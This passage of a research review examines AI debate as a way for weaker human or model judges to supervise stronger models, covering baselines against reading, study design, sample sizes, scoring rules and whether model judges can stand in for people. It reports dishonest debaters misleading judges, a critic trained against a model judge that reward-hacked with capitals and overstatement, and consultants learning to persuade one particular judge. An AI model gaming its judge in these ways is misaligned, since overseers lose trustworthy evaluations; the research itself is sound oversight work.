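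Carro and colleagues did not test panels against such a debater. Their debaters defended assigned statements and did not know the judges' beliefs, so the results describe average performance on those statements. Testing the case for juries requires debaters who have practised against the panel and can choose their own claims. The relevant measure would be the panel's accuracy on the claims where those debaters succeed most often.

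## Whether debate beats reading the source alone

Panels take up more of people's time on each question, which they could instead spend reading the source. To tell whether debate is worthwhile, we need to know how accurate people would be without it. That depends on how much they read. Someone who sees only the question can do little better than guess, while a hurried reader finds some of the evidence and a careful reader finds most of it.

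The table compares judges' accuracy with debate to each of these alternatives, starting with guessing.

| Study | What debate judges could see | Alternative | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | The judge's belief beforehand | 41% | 58% | +16 |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations and arguments | The judge's starting guess | about 50% | 84% | +34 |
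| Khan and colleagues | Quotations and arguments | Other people's guesses | 60% | 88% | +28 |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story for 90 seconds, quotations and arguments | Story for 90 seconds | 65–69% | 70–71% | +2 to +4 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story for five minutes per verdict, quotations and arguments | The same without arguments | 81% | 78% | −3 |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations and arguments | Full reading (estimate) | 92.5% | 84% | −8.5 |
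| Khan and colleagues | Quotations and arguments | Full reading (figure from QuALITY) | 89% | 88% | −1 |

The figures for the two-turn experiment leave out abstentions and show only what arguments added to the story and quotations.

Judges given a debate clearly do better than guessing, and those who can't see the story may be almost as accurate as people who read all of it. Only the one-turn experiment compared debate with quickly skimming the story, and the small gain from debate there came from the quotations rather than the arguments.

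### Guessing and full reading

Guessing is a weak baseline when judges cannot see the story, since almost any quotation helps. Carro and colleagues hid no text, but their participants could not look anything up either. For questions about technology, a web search is the natural equivalent of reading the source. Ten people in Recchia and colleagues' study searched on their own, but that study had no debates on the same questions.

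The last row probably overstates how close debate comes to full reading. The 89% for full reading comes from Pang and colleagues, who sampled only about 160 hard questions, so its margin of error is roughly five points either way. Khan and colleagues also filtered their questions more strictly, so full readers would probably score higher on those.

One way to express the result is the share of the gap between guessing and full reading that debate closes:

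$$\frac{\text{debate}-\text{guessing}}{\text{full reading}-\text{guessing}}$$

By the table's figures, Khan and colleagues' debates closed 28 points of the 29-point gap, or 97%. That share falls to 80% if full readers would score 95% on these questions, and to 70% if they would score 100%.

Khan and colleagues measured full reading with language models as judges. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it had the story and 75.6% when it had a debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that all four of their model judges did best with the article. These results are from 2024 and may not carry over to people, who tire and skip things in a long text. But they are a reason to measure full reading in human experiments instead of using a figure from elsewhere.

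### What a skim achieves

In the one-turn experiment, judges who saw the debaters' material still had the story, so the experiment tests whether a debate helps judges who are skimming the story, but not whether it can replace skimming. No study in the table compared judges who saw a debate without the story to judges who only had a quick look at the same story.

A rough comparison across studies suggests that a debate helps judges more than 90 seconds of reading does. Judges who had the story for 90 seconds were right a little under 70% of the time, while judges of debates in which the story was hidden from them were right 84–88% of the time. But the readers were Mechanical Turk workers, whereas the debate judges were practised students or vetted annotators and had much more time.

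The two-turn experiment suggests that better readers with more time would close much of this difference. Its freelancers had up to five minutes per verdict with the story and the debaters' quotations. Without seeing any arguments, they reached 81% accuracy, or 79% if each abstention counts as half right. That is only five to nine points below the hidden-story debates, though these readers also had the quotations to guide them.

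### Equal minutes

A session in Michael and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The average story had 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words, and would take about 20 minutes. In 90 seconds a reader could read about 360 words, or 7% of the story. In four minutes they could read a fifth of it, or search for several names and phrases and read the text around each one.

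Judging a debate also takes longer than reading it. Khan and colleagues report that annotators spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements. That is more than nine minutes each, although the average includes practice verdicts and sessions in which annotators questioned the debaters. In nine minutes, someone could instead read over 40% of the story.

None of the main studies had readers spend as long with the story alone as other judges spent on a debate. The two-turn experiment comes closest, because judges had the same five-minute limit with and without arguments. But both groups had the quotations, and they may have spent different amounts of time within the limit. In the one-turn experiment, adding quotations to the story made judges more accurate and reduced their median time from 69 seconds to 54.

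It isn't clear how much extra time would help readers. Longer time limits hardly helped in the one-turn pilot, but even the longest was far too short to read a story. Accuracy might rise slowly until readers have enough time to follow the plot, and then rise quickly.

Reading a source also takes less time per question when people have several questions about it. Pang and colleagues estimate that their untimed workers spent 50 to 60 minutes reading a text, answering 20 questions about it and rating each question. That is about three minutes per question, less than it takes to read one debate. Judges in the hidden-story experiments could answer only one question per story, so they could never spread the reading time over several questions.

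Debate should therefore save the most time on a long source that people consult once. A 100,000-word report takes about seven hours to read. Michael and colleagues find it promising that debaters needed to reveal so little of each story. However, Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to much larger bodies of evidence. With more evidence, debaters might need more quotations, and an honest debater might miss the decisive passage more often.

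### Questions that hurried readers fail

The choice of questions also affects the comparison. Most hurried readers failed the questions in QuALITY's hard subset, so readers who skim will do worse on them than on ordinary questions about the same stories.

An invented example helps distinguish the real effect of this selection from bad luck. Suppose a hurried reader has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the set and a 40% chance in the other half. Five readers try each question, and the researchers keep the questions that at least three readers get wrong.

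| Hurried readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| On all questions | 60% |
| New readers, on the selected questions | 43% |
| The original five, on the selected questions | 29% |

Accuracy drops from 60% to 43% because the selected questions are harder to answer in a hurry. The further drop to 29% is due to chance, and new readers would not show it.

Difficulty also depends on the conditions. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges with only the story did worst on questions whose wrong answer had tempted only people who read the full story. The researchers had expected them to do worst on questions whose wrong answer had tempted hurried readers. Those questions may have been easier for the judges because they had 90 seconds instead of 45 and two options instead of four, but the researchers had no compelling explanation for the result.

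Michael et al. and Khan et al. also left out questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, which are the ones a keyword search is most likely to solve. Requiring every untimed reader to be right removes questions that careful readers find ambiguous. These filters make skimming look worse and full reading look better than they would on a random sample of questions.

Testing debate on questions that people can't answer quickly makes sense, because those are the ones they need help with. But the results then apply only to such questions. If supervisors used debate for everything, they would use it on many questions that a quick search could settle.

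### Information or argument

If debate beat reading in an equal-time test, it might be because the debaters found the right passages rather than because they argued well. Several results suggest this. Judges in the one-turn experiment did best with quotations and no arguments, and so did Khan and colleagues' model judges. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human annotators after one of their pilots, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

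Human consultants at New York University revealed more of the story than debaters did, yet judges were less accurate with the consultants, so the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. Which passages the judge sees also matters, and an opponent has a reason to supply the ones that a dishonest consultant would hide. In the debate about Pashkov, an honest debater who could only quote might have won with the passage about the planted invoice.

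So an opponent could be useful even if the arguments are not, because two models could each search the source for evidence and the judge could compare what they found. The arguments may still help by explaining why a passage matters and by prompting a debater to look for a quotation that refutes a particular claim. If a claim gains credibility because the opponent fails to refute it, that benefit would also come from argument rather than from information.

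The distinction matters most for subjects with nothing to quote, such as OpenAI's physics puzzles. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

### When nothing is hidden

An experiment can test the effect of argument more directly by letting the judge see everything the debaters see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues did this with language models as judges, on tasks that included mathematics, logic and science questions. They compared debate with direct answering, in which the judge model answers the question without help.

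When an article was hidden, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest. On text tasks with nothing hidden, the results varied:

- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, also did worse with debate.

Khan and colleagues had similar results when they used GPT-4 for both debaters and the judge on ten public benchmarks. Debate did worse than the best method without debate on nine of the ten.

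Kenton and colleagues suspect that training had made their AI judges better at answering questions than at judging debates. If so, the results may understate how much debate helps. The results may also poorly predict how debate would work with human judges, who could not answer many of these questions without help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues) offers an explanation for such mixed results, using newer models. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Unlike in the debates described so far, the critic doesn't have to oppose the proposer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

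The researchers tested five pairs of models and scored the judges by how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. For those three pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

In these three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good, and judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, the results cannot show whether either one alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues treat the rule as a hypothesis.

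A critic helps in these tasks by giving the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which a faulty program gives the wrong output. The judge had the information needed to find that input but had not found it. Similarly, a quotation points someone who has the story to a passage they could have found themselves. Rebuttals made no measurable difference here either.

The rule doesn't directly apply to debates with assigned sides. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, the writers knew far more than the judges, but half of them were defending the wrong answer, so a writer's side was no evidence of which answer was right.

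### An experiment that would separate them

To find out whether debate beats reading, and why, researchers could assign people at random to three conditions with the same questions and the same number of minutes:

- **Text:** the whole story, with a search function and no help from debaters.
- **Quotations:** only the verified passages that the two debaters chose.
- **Quotations and arguments:** the full debate, with the rest of the story hidden.

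If people are more accurate with the full debate than with the text alone, debate beats reading for the same amount of time. Comparing their accuracy with the full debate and with only the quotations shows how much the arguments add. Comparing the quotations with the text shows whether two opposed experts find better evidence than people find for themselves.

The time limit should vary, because whether debate beats reading alone may depend on it. In 90 seconds the text group can only skim, in four minutes it can read about as much as a typical debate contains, and in 20 minutes it can finish the story. The questions should include a random sample as well as hard ones, so that the result does not depend on the selection described above.

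Researchers can create the quotations condition in two ways. They can delete the arguments from finished debates, which measures what the arguments contributed to those debates. This takes less work because the transcripts already exist, but some of the remaining passages will make little sense, since the debaters chose them to support a point. Researchers can instead ask for new quotations and tell the debaters that the judge will see nothing else. The debaters would then choose more self-explanatory passages, and the results would show how well people could do without arguments at all, which is more useful for deciding what to build.

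If people did as well with new quotations as with the full debate, developers could have models search for evidence on each side and leave out the arguments, where a dishonest debater has the most freedom to mislead. If the text group did best even at four minutes, there would be little reason to use debate on short documents, and researchers should test it on sources too long for a person to read.

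## How to design a study with human judges

Several of the experiments described so far had too few judgments to detect the differences they were designed to find, or compared groups of judges who differed before hearing any arguments. Researchers can avoid many of these problems with better planning.

### How many judgments

Suppose researchers expect judges to be right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, as in the New York University experiment with human experts. They want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (p < 0.05) if the difference is real. The number of independent judgments they need in each condition is

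$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1=0.84$ and $p_2=0.74$, this comes to about 256. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, so even if the true gap was ten points, they had only about a 50% chance of a significant result. Significant results from small samples also tend to overstate the true gap. In their study, an observed gap had to be about ten points to be significant, so if the true gap were five points, any significant gap in debate's favour would have been at least about twice the true one.

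Smaller gaps need far more data. Telling 84% from 79% takes about 940 judgments per condition. Researchers should therefore decide in advance the smallest gap, in percentage points, that would matter to them. Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand that 200 judges would be enough, but they assumed a conventional "medium" effect, which is a gap of 25 points between two conditions when judges are right about half the time. Detecting a gap between 48% and 58% would take nearly 390 judges per condition, and they had 80 in the consultancy condition and 92 in the debate condition.

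Judging costs much less than holding debates between people, because the debaters have to read every story. Khan and colleagues' annotators earned $35 an hour and spent about nine minutes on each judgment, or roughly $5.40, so 256 judgments in each of two conditions would cost under $3,000. With human debaters, Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results.

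### Several debates per judge

The figure of 256 assumes that every judgment is independent. If each judge contributes several, their errors are related, because a careless judge is careless in all of them. The required number then has to be multiplied by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of judgments per judge and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The judges in the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* averaged 8.8 debates each. The table uses eight.

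| Correlation $\rho$ | Multiplier | Judgments per condition | Judges per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 256 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 346 | 44 |
| 0.10 | 1.70 | 435 | 55 |
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 614 | 77 |

The New York University data allow a rough estimate of the correlation $\rho$, which equals the variance in judges' true accuracy divided by $p(1-p)$. The statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted implies that true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points in human debates and 13 in consultancies, which makes $\rho$ about 0.03 and 0.09 respectively. A study with eight judgments per judge would then need about 370 judgments per condition, from 47 judges. If each person judged only once, 256 judgments would be enough, but researchers would have to recruit and train 256 people per condition.

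Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, which stops judges from carrying lessons from one debate into the next but gives them no practice. If the same people judge both debates and consultancies, differences in their general skill cancel out of the comparison, so fewer judgments are needed. But half the judges must then start with debates and half with consultancies, which neither the New York University nor the COVID-19 researchers arranged.

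Questions cause the same problem as judges. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts on only 47 questions. Suppose that debate's true advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 47 questions, the average advantage then has a 95% margin of nearly six points either way, however many people judge each question. With 200 questions, the margin is under three points. The analysis should allow for both sources of variation, for example with

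$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct})=\alpha+\beta D+u_j+v_q+(a_j+b_q)D$$

Here $D$ is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, $u_j$ is the skill of judge $j$, and $v_q$ is how easy question $q$ is. The terms $a_j$ and $b_q$ let the effect of debate vary by judge and by question. Michael and colleagues included judge terms but no question terms, so their model supports claims about new judges better than claims about new questions. Adding questions costs little when the debaters are models but a great deal when they are people.

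### Recruiting, training and screening judges

Researchers should finish screening judges before they assign anyone to a condition, so that one condition doesn't get better judges than the other, as may have happened in the COVID-19 experiment.

Screening usually relies on questions with known answers, which a real supervisor may not have. Khan and colleagues avoided this by removing annotators who often disagreed with the group, but that method favours people who share the group's mistakes. Researchers could instead ask about the transcript, such as which debater quoted a line or whether a debater answered an objection. These questions have clear answers even when nobody knows which debater is right, and they test for inattention, the New York University judges' most common mistake. With any screening, the results apply only to people who pass, so researchers should also publish the accuracy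 of everyone they recruited.

Judges need to practice on separate questions and learn the answers afterwards, because even experienced judges were overconfident when nearly certain. It is harder to decide whether to continue this feedback during the main experiment. Michael and colleagues told judges the answer after every debate because they wanted to know how well people judge once they have adapted to the debaters. Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after training, which is closer to supervising a system on questions whose answers nobody can check.

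Each judge should answer only one question per story, since quotations from one debate could reveal the answer to another question. Someone who judges eight debates and eight consultancies therefore needs sixteen stories. Michael and colleagues kept the reading manageable by having two or three participants read each story and everyone else judge questions about it. They discussed a story only after all its debates had finished.

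### Recording beliefs before the debate

Before seeing the arguments, judges should state their general view of the topic, their answer to the specific question and their confidence in that answer. Researchers can then detect effects that don't show up in final accuracy. For example, among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after the arguments, consultancy raised confidence by 20 points and debate raised it by 10.

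Recording judges' first answers does not remove the need to compare conditions, because a group that happens to start low has more room to improve, as in Carro and colleagues' debate condition. It is safer to assign judges to conditions at random, compare their final answers, and use their first answers to adjust for chance differences between groups.

Asking judges for a first answer may also make them reluctant to change it. Researchers can test for this by asking only a random half of the judges for one.

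### Rounds, probabilities and length

To keep judges from stopping too soon, Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind. Their debates averaged 2.7 rounds, so if 10–20% end after one round, making those continue for another would lengthen the average by only 4–7%. Requiring another round after every change of mind would lengthen debates more, and because a judge may keep changing sides, it also calls for a maximum length. They did not test either requirement. A researcher could impose both on a random half of the debates to measure how many wrong verdicts they prevent and how many right ones they undo.

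Judges should give probabilities under a proper scoring rule, which gives judges their best average score when they report what they believe. Paying judges in proportion to the probability they put on the correct answer is not proper. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right would earn 0.7 on average by claiming to be certain, but only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by being honest. The logarithmic rule used at New York University and the Brier score both remove this incentive to exaggerate. The logarithmic rule's penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so researchers may want to restrict answers to between 1% and 99%.

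A leaderboard like the one at New York University can undo a proper scoring rule's incentive for honesty, because a judge who cares only about coming first may do better by reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe. Small payments for each debate avoid this problem, but they add to the budget, and judges need the rule explained with examples.

The order of the speeches also needs balancing. Carro and colleagues made two versions of each of their 100 debates, with the two sides in opposite order. This is easy when judges read finished transcripts. In live debates where one side replies to the other, researchers can at least choose at random which side speaks last.

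Equal word limits matter because Parrish and colleagues found that people find longer arguments more persuasive, regardless of who is right. They matter even more with trained debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a critic trained to convince a model judge wrote in bold and capitals and called flaws "catastrophic" and "irrefutable". The researchers had to limit the critic's visible output because accuracy collapsed during training without a limit. They acknowledge that a limit may also cut substantive criticism. A study can strip formatting from all speeches without needing a larger sample. It can also compare a short limit with a long one, but each extra limit needs its own sample.

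### Classifying errors

An error analysis should cover correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. Michael and colleagues' table covers only the 24 human debates that judges got wrong, and classifying all 154 would take about six times as long. A faster option is to classify the 24 wrong verdicts and a random 50 of the 130 correct ones, then count each of those 50 as 2.6 verdicts to represent all 130.

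Researchers should define the categories of judge error, with an example of each, before reading the results. Software can record some of them, such as whether a judge stopped after one round or had just changed sides. Two people who took no part in the debates should code the rest separately, without knowing the official answer or whether the verdict was correct. These coders can't tell from the transcript alone whether a debater missed important evidence, so they should then read the story and assess both debaters, still without seeing the official answer. A careful reader will often work out the answer anyway, so this second pass is only partly blind.

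The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If each coder applies a label to 20% of the verdicts and they agree on 84% of all verdicts, kappa is only 0.5, because chance alone would produce 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% agreement. A category with such a low kappa needs a clearer definition before anyone draws conclusions from it.

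Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, propose recording the ordered transcript, each piece of evidence with its source, the judge's expertise, and the verdict with the judge's written reasons. The paper presents no data, but such records would let other researchers apply new categories later. The judge's reasons call for some caution, because people may not know what persuaded them. A habit such as stopping early may also be reliably linked to wrong verdicts without causing them. Randomly requiring an extra round would show whether stopping early is a cause.

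### Panels

Researchers studying panels should assign several people to the same transcript in advance and have each record an answer, a probability and a reason before any discussion. They can then apply every voting rule to the same answers and measure how much the judges' errors overlap. If the judges talk first, researchers cannot recover their independent answers.

After the discussion, each judge should answer privately again before the group gives a joint verdict. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the discussion changed the judges' minds or only the group's decision. The main drawback of panels is that three judges produce only one group verdict. Judges who have talked to each other are also no longer independent, so the analysis has to treat each discussion group as a unit.

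### Stronger forms of consultancy

A judge in an ordinary consultancy hears about only one answer, so any advantage for debate could come from hearing both sides rather than from the debaters challenging each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes two baselines that help separate these explanations. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates the consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the resulting probabilities. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

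| Protocol | Both answers get an advocate | Judge compares them directly | Advocates see each other's speeches | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | No | No | No | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Yes | No | No | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Yes | Yes | No | 75% |
| Debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | 77% |

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the New York University experiment and from Khan and colleagues. The questions came from QuALITY's hard subset, with the story hidden from the judge. Debate beat single consultancy by nine points but double consultancy by only two, so most of its lead over single consultancy came from having an advocate for each answer and comparing their arguments.

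Averaging helps because it cancels a judge's general tendency to agree with the consultant. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a 90% probability after hearing an honest consultant and 30% after hearing a dishonest one. In single consultancy, this judge always sides with the consultant and is right half the time. Ensembled consultancy averages the two probabilities to 60%, so it gives the correct answer every time. This works because the judge, though too trusting, trusts the honest consultant more. The tendency to agree can be strong. Before training, the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time.

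Ensembled consultancy would need two human judges per question, because a person who has heard one consultant can't judge the same question afresh with the other. Averaging their answers would also give the benefit of pooling two judges, so the fair comparison is with the average of two people who judged the same debate.

Double consultancy is simpler. It takes a judge about as long as a debate, and the researchers only have to keep each side from reading the other's speeches. If judges can ask questions, the software must also prevent a question to one consultant from revealing what the other said. In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, the writers argued for opposite answers without reading each other's arguments, so it was in effect a double consultancy in which judges could also see the story. Neither they nor the other teams compared double consultancy with a full debate using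 human judges.

Such a comparison may show only a small difference. Detecting a gap between 77% and 75% would take over 7,000 independent judgments per condition, or about $77,000 for two conditions at the rate above. With 1,200 judgments per condition, a study could detect a five-point gap. If it found none, developers could reasonably conclude that the exchange between debaters adds little to judges' accuracy on such questions. Rebuttals might still discourage lies during training, but a test with fixed debaters can't show this. The study also needs a group that reads the source for an equal amount of time, because double consultancy can't show whether judges would do better without advocates.

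### When neither answer is right

In nearly all the human experiments, judges knew that exactly one of the two answers was correct, so they could choose by elimination. A judge who caught a debater lying about one answer could pick the other without any good evidence for it. A supervisor checking two proposals from AI systems has no guarantee that exactly one of them is correct.

In 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested model judges without guaranteeing that exactly one solution was correct. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution to a programming problem, and a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each solution was correct. It could accept or reject both. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after a consultancy, in which the two models argued separately.

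The judge also accepted 90% of incorrect solutions after debates, compared with 39% after consultancies and 30% when it saw only the solutions. Elasky and Nakasako think that two confident debaters answering each other's objections made it seem that one of them had to be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the solutions, and about three-quarters of those changes were for the worse.

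The result comes from small models, and both solutions were correct in 82% of the programming rounds, so the failures occurred in a minority of cases. Debate's effect also depends on its form. In the later study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic free to agree or disagree with a single solution made some judges less likely to accept wrong ones. It is unknown whether people would make the same mistake as GPT-5-nano, but existing debate experiments could not have detected it if they did.

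QuALITY makes it easy to test human judges on debates with no right answer, because every question has three wrong options. On a fifth of the trials, researchers could give the debaters two of these and let the judge answer "neither". They should tell judges that both answers may be wrong. A study with 256 ordinary judgments per condition would need 64 more in each. That would be enough to detect a gap of about 25 points on the trials with no right answer, half the size of the gap in Elasky and Nakasako's test. However, judges may also become more hesitant on the ordinary questions, which would make their accuracy hard to compare with earlier studies.

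### Can models stand in for people?

Model judges can produce thousands of verdicts quickly and cheaply, but three experiments that used both model and human judges show no consistent relation between the two.

| Experiment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% in debate, 78% in consultancy | 76% in debate, 54% in consultancy |
| COVID-19 claims | 70.1% in debate | 78.5% in debate, when told to play a person with a given background |
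| Carro and colleagues | Rose from 41% to 58% with debate | From a rise of 6 points (GPT-5.2) to a fall of 25 (Gemma 3 4B) |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, both human and model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the gap was twice as large for models. The models were less accurate than people in that experiment but more accurate on COVID-19. One likely reason is that models can know little or nothing about a hidden story but may have learned the facts about COVID-19 in training.

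Prior knowledge also affected Carro and colleagues' results. Without debate, the five commercial models they tested chose the right statement 85–93% of the time, so debate could not raise their accuracy much. With debate, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Instructing a model to hold a belief did not make it behave like a person who holds it. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief. Debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, while consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%. A team using this model to choose a protocol for misinformed judges would have chosen consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 4% to 20% after debates. Carro and colleagues point out that their instructions told the judge both to keep to the assigned view and to revise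 it for good reasons, so the models may have been responding to the instructions as much as to the arguments.

Models may be more useful for comparing arguments than for predicting verdicts. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models' ratings of 631 debate speeches, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of 15 people per speech. Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written ones. One of the strongest gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5 on average, almost two points below the human ratings. So a model's ranking of drafts may match people's even if its scores don't. But these were single speeches on controversial topics, with no opponent and no correct answer, so agreement on their quality doesn't show that models and people are misled by the same lies.

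In consultancy, even rankings may not carry over from one judge to another. In the self-play experiments, debaters' win rates before the trained judge and before an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, but consultants' win rates correlated at only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned to persuade one particular judge. If a model selects the consultants' arguments for a human study, those arguments may be less persuasive to people than they could be, which would make consultancy look safer than it is.

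Models are still a good way to test software, instructions and word limits before paying human judges. AISI has called for small trials to improve the design of human studies, and researchers could use a pilot with models to fix obvious faults before those trials. They can also use model judges to find questions that a model answers correctly without any debate, a sign that the material may have been in its training data.

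Researchers could reduce the number of human verdicts needed in the main experiment by having a model judge every transcript and people judge a random sample of them. They would then correct the model's average by the average difference between model and human verdicts in the sample. The reduction is at most a fraction $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between whether the model is right and whether a person is right on the same transcript. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number by at most 9% and one of 0.5 by at most 25%, so a study of human judges still needs nearly as many people unless models and people mostly fail on the same transcripts.
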